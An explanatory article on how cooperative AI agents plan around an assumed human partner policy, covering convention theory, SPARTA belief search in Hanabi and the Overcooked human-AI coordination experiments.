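# AI assistants that plan on an assumed human policy

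## What does it mean to plan on a policy the human never agreed to?

An AI system that works alongside a person usually has to choose an action before it can see what the person will do. A robot arm begins to hold out a screwdriver before the mechanic's hand has moved. A program that plays a cooking game sets off towards the stove before its human teammate has decided where to go. To choose well, the system needs some expectation of what the person will do. Its designers commonly supply a simulated human, and the system plans as if the real person will behave the same way. The real person has usually never heard of this simulated human and hasn't agreed to act like it. If the two happen to act alike, the pair can work together efficiently. If they don't, the system carries out its part of a joint plan that the person isn't following.

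Work on the problem comes from game theory, robotics and reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error, using rewards). These fields share a small set of terms.

### Policies, partners and best responses

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation. Someone who cycles to work on dry days, takes the bus in the rain and tosses a coin when it is cloudy has a policy for commuting. A policy also covers situations that have not come up yet, so watching the commuter for a week in June reveals only part of it.

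In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase come close to playing one, since they either both succeed or both fail. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, write such games as a multi-agent Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a single reward function. Because the players share one reward function, none can gain by misleading another.

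A *partner model* is the policy that a planner assumes its partner follows. Someone who starts a curry on the assumption that a flatmate will bring home rice is using one. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given partner policy: curry if the flatmate brings rice, pasta if the flatmate comes home with nothing. Write $U(\pi, \sigma)$ for the average reward when the assistant follows policy $\pi$ and the human follows $\sigma$. An assistant with partner model $\hat{\sigma}$ computes

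$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} U(\pi, \hat{\sigma})$$

and then earns $U(\pi^*, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is whatever the human really does. The true $\sigma$ appears nowhere in the maximisation. A very good optimiser will therefore find an excellent reply to $\hat{\sigma}$, and this reply may be a poor one to the person in the room.

### Convention, agreement and prediction

Often several ways of working together are equally good, and the partners only need to be using the same one. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the standard philosophical account of how people manage this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), two people want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They don't care which, so each gets 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. *Convention for One* (2026) points out that dancing is slightly different,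 because one partner has to step forward while the other steps back. Signals pose a coordination problem too. If a sender has two signals for two facts, either way of pairing them works, provided that the receiver uses the same pairing.

Lewis calls a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation a convention if it meets five conditions. Everyone conforms to it. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as nearly everyone does. Everyone would have been just as ready to follow some other, incompatible regularity if the others had followed it, which makes the convention arbitrary. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

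None of Lewis's five conditions requires an explicit agreement. Lewis took up an idea from David Hume, whose example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without speaking. People often coordinate this way, so the lack of an explicit agreement is not enough reason to object to an assistant. But each rower expects the other's stroke, and each has a reason to row his own because the other is relying on it. A person whose assistant has a hidden partner model may not know that the assistant is relying on them. Philosophers still dispute how much the parties to a convention must know, and some reject the common-knowledge condition outright, but an expectation that exists only in one party's software is not enough for a convention on any account close to Lewis's.

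Predicting what someone will do doesn't require their agreement. A commuter may notice that a neighbour drives past the bus stop at ten past eight every morning, and may be right about it for months. If the commuter then stops checking the bus timetable and waits for a lift, they are relying on an arrangement the neighbour doesn't know about. If the neighbour works from home on Thursday, they have broken no promise. Talking to the neighbour could have changed what the neighbour did, while more observation would only have improved the commuter's forecast.

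How much an assistant needs to know about its partner depends on the task. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates behaviour that the rules dictate from behaviour that depends on a convention. In its running example, two players each pull one of four levers, and they score only if they pull the same lever and that lever carries a prize. When only one lever carries a prize, any sensible partner will pull it, so a planner only needs to know the rules. When two levers carry equal prizes, the rules don't determine which one to pull. Two regular partners will have drifted into using one of them, and a newcomer who guesses between the two will match such a partner half the time.

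### Where partner models come from

Some planners assume an optimal human. Carroll and colleagues built one that computes the best joint plan for both players, takes the first step of its own part, observes what the other player did, and then computes a new joint plan. Re-planning updates the players' positions but not the model of the human, so even after a person has dawdled, the new plan assumes they will move perfectly from now on. The planner also assumes that when several joint plans tie for best, the person will pick the same one it does.

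An assistant can also take its partner to be a copy of itself. This usually happens through *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, so programmers need not write the assumption down. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents who meet head-on and can pass each other on the left or on the right. Either side works, but a good partner would switch if the human clearly preferred the other. A self-play agent only has to coordinate with itself, so it can settle on one side and never learn to switch. Training a population of agents together helps less than one might hope because, as Strouse and colleagues note, a shared reward encourages them all to play the same way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues) adds that every member of a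 pool of self-play partners is assumed to maximise the game's score, so none of them resembles a person who likes carrying plates and avoids handling onions.

Recorded play provides some evidence about how people act. In *behaviour cloning*, a program learns from logs of human games to map each situation to a probability for each action. Carroll and colleagues did this with about 16 recorded games for each of their kitchens. The resulting model assumes that the next person will behave like a mixture of the people in the logs. If half of the recorded players always pass on the left and the other half always pass on the right, a simple clone passes on the left half the time, though none of the players do. The logs also show people playing with other people rather than with the assistant. A clone does not adapt to the assistant as the game goes on, whereas Carroll and colleagues saw that real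 players do.

Finally, the designer can pick an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, and program the assistant with its share. Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, discusses imposed conventions, or "social laws", for agents that share one utility function. This is sensible for a fleet of warehouse robots, because the same designer programs every robot to follow the convention, but a designer who programs only the assistant can't ensure that the human follows the convention too. Search algorithms that start from a *blueprint policy* make the same assumption, since they take this joint policy as agreed among all players beforehand.

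### A table, some chairs and one probability

A small constructed example shows what a wrong partner model costs. A robot and a person are clearing a room. The robot can go to one end of a heavy table, which pays 8 if the person takes the other end and 1 if the person does something else. Or it can carry chairs by itself, which pays 4 whatever the person does. (The 8 and the 1 come from a diagram that Carroll and colleagues use for the same kind of mistake; the chairs are an addition.) Let $p$ be the probability that the person goes to the table. The table plan is worth, on average,

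$$8p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 7p,$$

and this exceeds 4 only when $p > 3/7$, or about 0.43.

If the robot's partner model assumes that the person always goes to the table, the robot sets $p$ to 1, values the table plan at 8, and chooses it every time. But if the true probability is 0.2, the table plan earns an average reward of $1 + 7 \times 0.2 = 2.4$, while the chair plan would have earned 4.

The partner model can also be very inaccurate without reducing the robot's reward. If the true probability is 0.5, the robot still expects 8 and gets only 4.5 on average, but the table is the right choice because 4.5 is better than 4. An error in the model reduces reward only when it puts the estimated probability on the wrong side of the threshold. A human model's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to its usefulness.

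Agreeing on a plan can also earn more than predicting the person accurately. If the robot learns that $p$ is really 0.2, it switches to the chairs and earns 4, and refining its estimate further won't earn it more. If it instead asks "table first?" and the person nods and means it, $p$ rises to nearly 1 and the pair earns nearly 8. The calculation simplifies by treating $p$ as fixed while the robot acts, since a person who sees the robot waiting at one end of a table may well come to help.

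### Why an opponent's mistakes do less harm

Self-play has produced agents that perform impressively against human experts at Go and StarCraft, although these agents also planned for someone unlike the person they met. Carroll and colleagues attribute this success to the games being competitive. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a careful player plans for the most damaging reply. If such a plan guarantees a reward of $v$ against the best possible opponent, it earns at least $v$ against any other. In their diagram, the AI picks a branch on which a perfect opponent would hold it to 3, but the human blunders and the AI gets 7. By contrast, the robot and its partner share a reward, which falls from 8 to 1 when the partner fails to turn up at the table.

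Preparing for a perfect opponent protects an agent only partly. The agent may miss a line of play that would beat a particular weak opponent by a wider margin, and it has no guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games.

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that different equilibria are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, so each player can follow their part of a different one and lose nothing. This isn't true when the players need each other, as the two diners do. Meeting at Luigi's is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at Fabio's. If one diner goes to Luigi's and the other goes to Fabio's, each has played their part of an equilibrium flawlessly, but both eat alone. A human who deviates from the assumed policy is therefore often just following another perfectly good one.

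The worst-case reasoning used in competitive games doesn't solve the assistant's problem either. A robot that always planned for the worst case would compare a payoff of 1 for the table plan with 4 for carrying chairs, and would always carry chairs. It would do so even with a person who goes to the table nine times out of ten, when the table plan is worth 7.3 on average.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

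Much of the evidence about assumed partners comes from two common-payoff games. One is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about cooking in an awkwardly laid-out kitchen, which Carroll and colleagues made for research. Two chefs move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step a chef can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with what is in front of them. Both players can see everything, so the difficulty is dividing the work and avoiding collisions. In one of the kitchens, neither chef can serve a soup alone.

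*Hanabi* is a card game for two to five players in which everybody sees the other players' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared information tokens, which the team can regain by discarding or by completing a stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the published rules a team that loses all three scores nothing.

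Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell players the colour and number of every card they need to play. Players therefore have to get more out of a hint than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) distinguishes this content from the conventions that experienced human pairs add to it. One such convention, given in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020), is that hints should point to playable cards where possible. Another is that players discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Groups can agree on such rules openly or develop them gradually, and artificial agents that train together also develop rules. Carroll and colleagues cite a team of agents that used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code that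 no human partner would understand straight away.

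## Where does the assumption enter the planner's calculation?

A planning program uses its partner model to interpret what the partner has just done and to forecast what the partner will do next. Two Hanabi players do the same if they share a code in which a red hint means "your newest card is playable". The player who receives the hint learns that she can play a card she can't see, and the player who gave it can expect her to play that card on the next turn.

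These two uses appear as separate terms in the formulas of SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, designed it to improve on a blueprint policy during a game. The blueprint may be a set of hand-written rules or a policy learned through self-play. Lerer and colleagues assume that it is deterministic, prescribing exactly one action in each situation, and that it is common knowledge among the players. In the single-agent version, one player searches for better actions than the blueprint's, knowing that everyone else follows the blueprint.

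People play Hanabi in a similar way. Lerer and colleagues cite Bard and colleagues' observation that human players typically start from a convention, then look for their own best action assuming their partners will follow it. The difference is that a human player's partners usually know the convention.

### Interpreting the partner's last action

A Hanabi player can't see its own cards, so SPARTA keeps a belief over the hands it might be holding. In the two-player game there are at most about ten million of these, few enough for a computer to store one by one. Each time the partner acts, the program updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

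$$B^i(\tau_t)=\frac{B^i(\tau_{t-1})\;\pi^j(a^j_t\mid\tau_{t-1})\;P(o^i_t\mid\tau_{t-1},a^j_t)}{\sum_{\tau'_{t-1}}B^i(\tau'_{t-1})\;\pi^j(a^j_t\mid\tau'_{t-1})\;P(o^i_t\mid\tau'_{t-1},a^j_t)}$$

- $i$ is the searching player, $j$ is the partner and $t$ is the turn.
- $\tau_t$ is one possible history of the game up to turn $t$, including the cards that player $i$ can't see, and $B^i(\tau_t)$ is the probability that player $i$ gives to it.
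- $a^j_t$ is the action that the partner has just taken, and $\pi^j(a^j_t\mid\tau_{t-1})$ is the probability of that action under the partner's policy if the history so far is $\tau_{t-1}$.
- $o^i_t$ is what player $i$ observes next, such as a card that the partner draws, and $P(o^i_t\mid\tau_{t-1},a^j_t)$ is its probability under the rules of the game.
- The denominator adds up the same product over every possible history $\tau'_{t-1}$, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

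The old belief and the rules of the game supply everything in this formula except $\pi^j$, for which SPARTA uses the blueprint. Because the blueprint is deterministic, this factor is always 1 or 0. For each hand the program might be holding, it works out what the partner would have done under the blueprint. If the partner did something else, the program sets the probability of that hand to 0.

### Predicting the rest of the game

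When its own turn comes, the program estimates how many points each legal action will lead to. The value of an action is an average over the histories that are still possible:

$$Q_{\pi_b}(\tau^i_t,a^i)=\sum_{\tau_t\in\beta^i_t}B^i(\tau_t)\,Q_{\pi_b}(\tau_t,a^i)$$

Within a single history, the value is the average reward over the ways the game could continue from there:

$$Q_{\pi_b}(\tau_t,a^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'_T\sim P(\tau'_T\mid\pi_b,\tau_t,a^i)}\,R_t(\tau'_T)$$

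Here $a^i$ is the action under consideration and $\pi_b$ is the blueprint for all the players. The symbol $\tau^i_t$ stands for everything player $i$ has seen and done so far, and $\beta^i_t$ is the set of histories that still have a probability above 0. The symbol $\tau'_T$ stands for a finished game, where $T$ is the last turn, and $R_t(\tau'_T)$ is the reward the team collects in that game from turn $t$ onwards. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over finished games.

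The program estimates these averages with rollouts. It draws a hand from the belief, tries each legal action with that hand, and simulates the rest of the game with every player, including itself, following the blueprint. After at least 100 rollouts per action, it stops simulating the actions that are clearly behind. It departs from the blueprint only if another action looks better by more than a threshold, which Lerer and colleagues set at 0.05 points.

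The partner model enters this calculation through $\pi_b$, which determines everything that happens after the action. SPARTA therefore can't discover a pair of actions that helps only if both players leave the blueprint, because the partner follows the blueprint in every rollout. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) call this a critical limitation in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*.

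### A red hint from someone who doesn't know the code

A constructed example shows how the belief update can go wrong. An assistant is playing Hanabi with a human. After it has considered the cards it can see and the literal content of the human's latest hint, it gives its newest card a probability of 0.3 of being playable. The hint was "red", and under the blueprint a player gives a red hint only when the other player's newest card is playable. Let $h$ be the probability that the partner hints red when the card is playable, and $g$ the probability that the partner hints red when it isn't. Then

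$$P(\text{playable}\mid\text{red})=\frac{0.3\,h}{0.3\,h+0.7\,g}.$$

Under the blueprint, $g$ is 0, so the assistant's belief rises to 1 and it plays the card. But this human hints red regardless of the newest card, perhaps to protect a different card that the team will need later. The hint is true and within the rules. For this human, $g$ equals $h$, so the two cancel and the right belief is still 0.3. Playing the card therefore fails 70% of the time, and the team loses a life with each failure.

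The assistant can also be right about the cards but wrong in its forecast of how the human will respond to a hint. Suppose that early in the game the human's newest card is a red 1, which is playable, and the assistant sees that the human also holds a red 5. If the assistant names the number, most people will play the 1. If it names the colour, then under the blueprint the human will play the 1 and also know that the 5 is red, so "red" scores higher in the rollouts. But the human doesn't know the code and discards a card instead.

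The two errors have different later effects. A misinterpreted hint leaves the assistant with a false belief about the cards, which can spoil its plans even if the human follows the blueprint perfectly from then on. Running more rollouts doesn't help, because they all draw their hands from the same belief. Later evidence can't fully correct it either, because each update multiplies the old probabilities, so a hand assigned probability 0 stays at 0.

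A wrong forecast does not by itself change what the assistant believes about the cards, and the human's next action shows that the forecast was wrong. But SPARTA doesn't revise the blueprint in response, so its next rollouts will repeat the forecast. It also interprets the unexpected discard as if the human had followed the blueprint. The human can see the assistant's hand, so under the blueprint the choice between playing and discarding may depend on that hand. The assistant may then draw a false conclusion about its own cards from a discard that didn't depend on them.

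In a game without hidden information, such as the simplified *Overcooked*, the assumption affects only the planner's forecast of its partner's actions, because the planner has nothing hidden to infer from the partner's movements.

### Knowing that the other player knows

The red-hint code requires more of the players than a shared habit. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) analyses a Hanabi move called the finesse, using a logic that can express who knows whose strategy. Ann, Beth and Carl (names added here) play in that order. Ann sees that Beth holds a playable 1 and Carl holds a 2. If Ann tells Beth about the 1, Beth will play it, and the team gets one card for one hint. If Ann tells Carl about the 2 instead, Beth may reason that Ann would only have done so if Beth had the 1 that must be played first. Beth then plays her 1, Carl plays his 2,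 and the team gets two cards for one hint.

Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that Beth can work out her card if she knows Ann's strategy, but not otherwise, because Ann might have given Carl that hint whatever Beth was holding. They also prove that Beth's knowledge isn't enough to make the move safe for Ann, who also has to know that Beth knows her strategy.

SPARTA's formulas assume that these same two requirements are met. The belief update is sound only if the receiver of a hint knows the giver's policy, and the forecast for a hint is sound only if the giver knows that the receiver will interpret it correctly. Sierra Miranda and Studer study a different problem, in which two agents must settle on one of two values without announcing the choice, and the choice must become common knowledge. They show that no finite chain of "she knows that he knows" is enough for this, so the strategy must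 be common knowledge from the start. A person who has never seen the blueprint does not even know the strategy it prescribes.

### When no possible hand is left

In the red-hint example, the assistant has removed every hand in which its newest card is unplayable. It then plays the card, which turns out to be unplayable, and this rules out every hand it had kept. Every product in the belief formula is now 0, and so is the denominator, so the program has no hand from which to start a rollout.

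The assistant can also end up with no possible hands in its belief before anyone plays a card. If earlier hints have shown that its newest card is useless, the blueprint gives a red hint probability 0 in every remaining hand, so receiving one rules them all out.

Human play can end the search even when the blueprint comes from human games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to imitate the players in about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online platform, and used it as SPARTA's blueprint. The policy models the players' average behaviour, so an individual player may take an action that the policy never would. The belief is then empty, and the search ends. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, which presents piKL3, an agent designed to play with people, Hu, Wu and colleagues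 (2022) warn that this can happen when a partner deviates "even slightly".

The simplest remedy is to keep the probabilities from reaching 0. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a Hanabi agent that mixes two beliefs to keep the calculation stable, giving a weight of 0.99 to a Bayesian belief like SPARTA's and 0.01 to a belief that uses only the literal content of hints. In the red-hint example, the mixture gives the newest card a probability of $0.99\times1+0.01\times0.3=0.993$ of being playable, so the belief no longer collapses, but the assistant will still play the card.

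A planner can also allow for some chance that the partner hints red without a playable card. If $h$ is 1, the belief falls to about 0.90 when $g$ is 0.05 and to about 0.68 when $g$ is 0.2. It reaches the correct 0.3 only when $g$ is as large as $h$, and then the assistant learns nothing about the newest card from a red hint, even from a partner who knows the code. How much to trust the hint depends on the partner, which a fixed allowance for error doesn't take into account.

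### Learned Belief Search

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced SPARTA's list of hands with a neural network. Their aim was to save computing time. The network looks at what the player has seen so far and predicts the player's own hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

$$P_\phi(f\mid\tau^i)=\prod_k P(f_k\mid f_1,\dots,f_{k-1},\tau^i)$$

Here $f$ is the hand, $f_k$ is its $k$-th card, and $\phi$ stands for the network's trained weights. The network predicts each card from the history $\tau^i$ and the cards already predicted. The search program draws hands from the network and discards any that contradict what the player can see. Its best-performing version also stops each rollout after 16 turns and uses an estimate of the remaining reward.

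Learned Belief Search scored 24.48 in standard two-player Hanabi, using a blueprint that scores 24.08 on its own. SPARTA scored 24.52 but took 215 seconds per game, compared with 47 for Learned Belief Search. In a variant with seven cards per hand, SPARTA ran out of memory, while Learned Belief Search raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

The network also makes a collapse much less likely. It still outputs a probability for each card after an action that the blueprint would never have produced, so the program usually has hands to simulate. If too few of the sampled hands are legal, the program falls back on the blueprint's action. The network failed completely at some point in 0.1% of games when the rollouts ran to the end of the game, and in 0.0083% with the shorter rollouts. The partner in these games followed the blueprint, so failures are probably more common with human partners.

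The network doesn't correct the misinterpretation, because it learned what hints mean from games in which everybody followed the blueprint. In the example, every red hint in those games came with a playable newest card, so a well-trained network will put the probability that the card is playable close to 1, whoever gives the hint. The partner also still follows the blueprint in the rollouts. Even when the real partner behaves as expected, the approximation lowers the score. In an experiment by Jacob and colleagues with one searching player, the score was 22.78 with a learned belief and 23.49 with the exact belief.

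Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, measured how much a learned belief helps with unfamiliar partners. They used thirteen Hanabi policies trained the same way with different random seeds, which averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and only 6.26 with one another. An agent trained to respond well to six of the policies scored 10.29 with the other seven. Adding search with a belief learned from one policy raised this to 11.32, and a belief learned from all six raised it to 12.01. The standard errors are about one point, so the gains are uncertain, but all three scores are only about half of what the policies average with their own copies.

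### What SPARTA's guarantee requires

Lerer and colleagues prove that searching can't make a team noticeably worse than the blueprint. If $V_{\pi_s}$ is the team's average reward with search and $V_{\pi_b}$ is its average reward with the blueprint alone, then

$$V_{\pi_s}-V_{\pi_b}\;\geq\;-\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $T$ is the maximum length of the game, $\Delta$ is the range of possible rewards, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $N$ is the number of rollouts per turn.

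The proof starts with a single turn. The blueprint's action is always one of the candidates, so a player with perfect estimates would never choose anything worse. With a finite number $N$ of rollouts, the player may pick a slightly worse action by mistake, and the size of this mistake shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The proof then adds search to one turn after another, each time under the assumption that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. Every turn adds at most one more such mistake, which gives the factor $T$.

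The bound is very loose in practice. In a 60-turn game of Hanabi with 20 possible actions and 10,000 rollouts per turn, it permits a loss of 600 points, although scores range only from 0 to 25. It is useful mainly because the permitted loss approaches zero as the number of rollouts grows.

The theorem requires that the game's length and rewards have limits and that the program can simulate the game correctly. It also has two premises about the partners. The searching player's belief must be exact, which requires knowing the policies the other players have actually been following, and those players must keep following the policies the team agreed on. More rollouts only reduce sampling error, so they can't make up for a failure of either premise. $V_{\pi_s}$ is the reward with a partner who satisfies both, so the inequality doesn't cover a game with someone who doesn't. Even if it did, it would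 only compare search with the blueprint, and an assistant that followed the blueprint without searching would also have played its newest card after the red hint.

If two players both want to search, they have to agree on more than the blueprint. In the multi-agent version of SPARTA, they also agree beforehand on the search procedure. When one of them searches, the others repeat its search exactly, down to the random seed. The searcher can see their cards and they can't, so they repeat the search for every set of cards that it might be looking at. This tells them what it would have done in each case, so they can interpret its action. Because there may be nearly ten million cases, the players also agree on a limit. If the number is above the limit, they wait for later hints to narrow it down, and any player who can't yet be sure of its belief plays the blueprint's action. With a limit of 10,000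 cases, the players could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%, but this took about a thousand times as many rollouts.

No human teammate could reproduce a program's search in this way. Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes perfect knowledge of the other agents' policies. They consider this reasonable for self-driving cars from a single company or robots working as a team in a factory, and they leave imperfect partner models to future work.

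### What happens when both players search without agreeing to

SPARTA works very well when its premises hold. The best previous agent for two-player Hanabi averaged 24.08 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 56.1% of games. With that agent as the blueprint, single-agent search raised the average to 24.53 and the share of perfect games to 71.1%, while multi-agent search raised them to 24.61 and 75.5%. Fickinger and colleagues later reached 24.62 with a method that searches for joint deviations, and SPARTA reached 24.66 with a stronger blueprint in the Learned Belief Search experiments.

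Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, have since set new Hanabi records for two to five players with a system called Ataraxos. It also learns its beliefs from its own self-play games and simulates the future with its own policy. Their version for Stratego, a competitive board game with hidden pieces, beat the game's most decorated human player with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, although it had learned only from its own games. But that player was an opponent, and the Hanabi records come from teams whose members share a policy, so neither result tests how well the system plays with a human partner.

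An experiment in the appendix of the SPARTA paper shows what happens when the partner breaks the assumption. Lerer and colleagues let both players search independently, each wrongly assuming that the other was following the blueprint. At first the beliefs sometimes ran out of possible states, so they added some uncertainty about the partner's policy. They also varied the threshold, which is the gain that a player must expect before it departs from the blueprint. The blueprint was SmartBot, a program with hand-written conventions, which averages 22.99 without search. The average scores were:

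| Threshold for departing from the blueprint | Uncertainty 0.05 | Uncertainty 0.1 | Uncertainty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 points | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 points | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| 0.5 points | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

Without a threshold, the two searching players scored 8.6 to 9.3 points less than when neither searched. Each departure from the blueprint looked like an improvement to the player who made it, but it misled the other player about the cards. With a threshold of 0.2, the players departed only for larger gains and scored up to 24.18. No setting beat the 24.21 that SmartBot achieves when only one player searches, or the 24.46 when both search by agreement. More uncertainty about the partner lowered the score at every threshold, probably because the partner still followed the blueprint much of the time, so softening the belief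 discarded information in its actions.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues repeated SPARTA's test with learned beliefs and saw a much smaller loss. Two independent searchers scored 24.34, compared with 24.48 for one searcher and 24.08 for the blueprint alone. The researchers also used a different blueprint and a threshold of 0.05, so the difference from SPARTA's results may not be due to the learned beliefs.

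Jacob and colleagues reduced the harm by making both players more predictable. Their human-imitating blueprint scored 19.72 when it always chose its most likely action. Adding search to one player raised the score to 22.78, but when both players searched independently, they scored only 19.98. Jacob and colleagues then made the search also favour actions that were likely under the blueprint. With a mild version of this preference, two independent searchers scored 23.72, compared with 23.07 for one, because each player stayed close enough to the blueprint for the other's beliefs to remain roughly right.

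## What happened when such agents cooked with people in Overcooked?

In the Hanabi experiments, the partner that broke the assumption was another program. Carroll and colleagues built their simplified *Overcooked* to test agents with human partners. Some of the agents had trained only with programs like themselves, and others had trained with a model of human play. The researchers tested both kinds in simulation and then with 60 people recruited online.

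### Five kitchens and two human models

The experiment used five kitchens, most of them designed to make one kind of coordination difficult. In Cramped Room, the chefs share a space so small that they easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they share a narrow loop and do best if they go round it in compatible directions. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef has a separate area, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter. Forced Coordination also separates the chefs, but one has the onions and dishes and has to pass them across a counter to the other, who has the pots and the serving area. In Counter Circuit, a longer loop surrounds a counter, and passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

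For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues divided the recorded human games into two sets and trained a clone on each. The agents could train or plan with the first clone. The second was a *human proxy*, a model that stands in for people in tests, and the agents didn't play with it before testing. Both clones sometimes repeated an action forever, for instance when two of them walked into each other, so the researchers made a clone take a random action if it was stuck in one place for three steps.

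One agent learned by self-play. Another came from a population of three agents that trained together. The program repeatedly replaced the worst of the three with a copy of the best and changed the copy's training settings. A third agent learned with the first clone as its partner. When it trained with the clone from the start, it tended to let the clone earn all the points, so in four of the kitchens its training began with self-play and phased in the clone.

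The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but they struggled to match even a plain clone when paired with the human proxy. The agent trained with a clone did clearly better with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the proxy itself, to see how well any agent could do with such a partner. Its scores were lower than those of two self-play agents together, because a slow partner limits the team's score. But the self-play agent scored far lower still with the proxy, so the proxy's slowness explains only part of its drop in score.

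### Planners that expected perfect movement

A planner can work out an action in any situation, even one that never came up in a training game, so if it fails with a human-like partner, lack of training can't be the reason. Carroll and colleagues tested two kinds of planner, though planning was computationally feasible in only two of the kitchens.

The first kind used *coupled planning with replanning*, which works out a new joint plan for both chefs after every step. It computes in advance how the two chefs can best move between any pair of positions, then searches for the best joint sequence of tasks, such as "get an onion" or "serve the dish", up to three deliveries ahead. Two such planners together scored higher than two self-play agents, but one paired with the human proxy scored far below what a planner with an accurate model of the proxy could reach. Much of the loss seemed to come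 from planning for a partner that moves optimally, since the proxy moved much more slowly, as people do.

A planner can also be wrong about which task the person has chosen. Carroll and colleagues illustrate a situation in which a person stands close to the dishes and a finished soup. The best joint plan is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion while the AI serves the soup, but the person is probably about to pick up a dish and serve the soup themselves. The planner keeps heading for its own dishes, and after each step it again predicts that the person will turn round.

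The second kind of planner took a partner model as given and searched for the best reply. It did well when the model was the human proxy's exact policy, but much worse when the model was the first clone, although both clones came from the same group of players. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made every agent deterministic, so the partner model always took its most probable action. If the planner expected the proxy to step aside and the proxy stayed put, both would act the same way when the situation recurred. The two often repeated the same few moves until the game ended, and earned little or nothing.

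The agent that learned with the same clone avoided this collapse. During training, the clone sampled its actions from a distribution, so the agent had practised with a partner that didn't always take the most likely action. A deterministic partner model had also caused trouble in Hanabi, where one unexpected action could rule out every possibility in the program's belief.

### Sixty people

Each of the 60 participants played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, for 400 steps per kitchen. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with this agent also scored higher than two people playing together. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the agent trained with a clone earned more than both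 the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. When Carroll and colleagues included all the games, the effect shrank to F(2,250) = 4.10 (p ≈ .02), and the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). The exclusions are reasonable for a test of cooperation, but an assistant sold to the public would also meet people who behave this way.

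Carroll and colleagues also describe how the agents failed, though as impressions rather than measurements. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected movement in one direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so they and the agents kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with a clone was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect a soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

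Using the human model helped less with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup right and then down, even if somebody was standing in the way. Players learned to keep that corner clear, and the score recovered, but only because they did all the adapting. The clone also predicted people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why the agent trained with it gained less there.

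### A human model, or just more practice?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clone acts somewhat randomly, so an agent that trains with one gets into many situations that self-play never produces. Perhaps this practice helped, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, since population training should also make an agent more robust and hadn't solved the problem. But their population had only three agents, which shared a network design and trained together, so it offered little variety. The planners are better evidence against this explanation, because they don't need practice and still failed. Even so, the researchers accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

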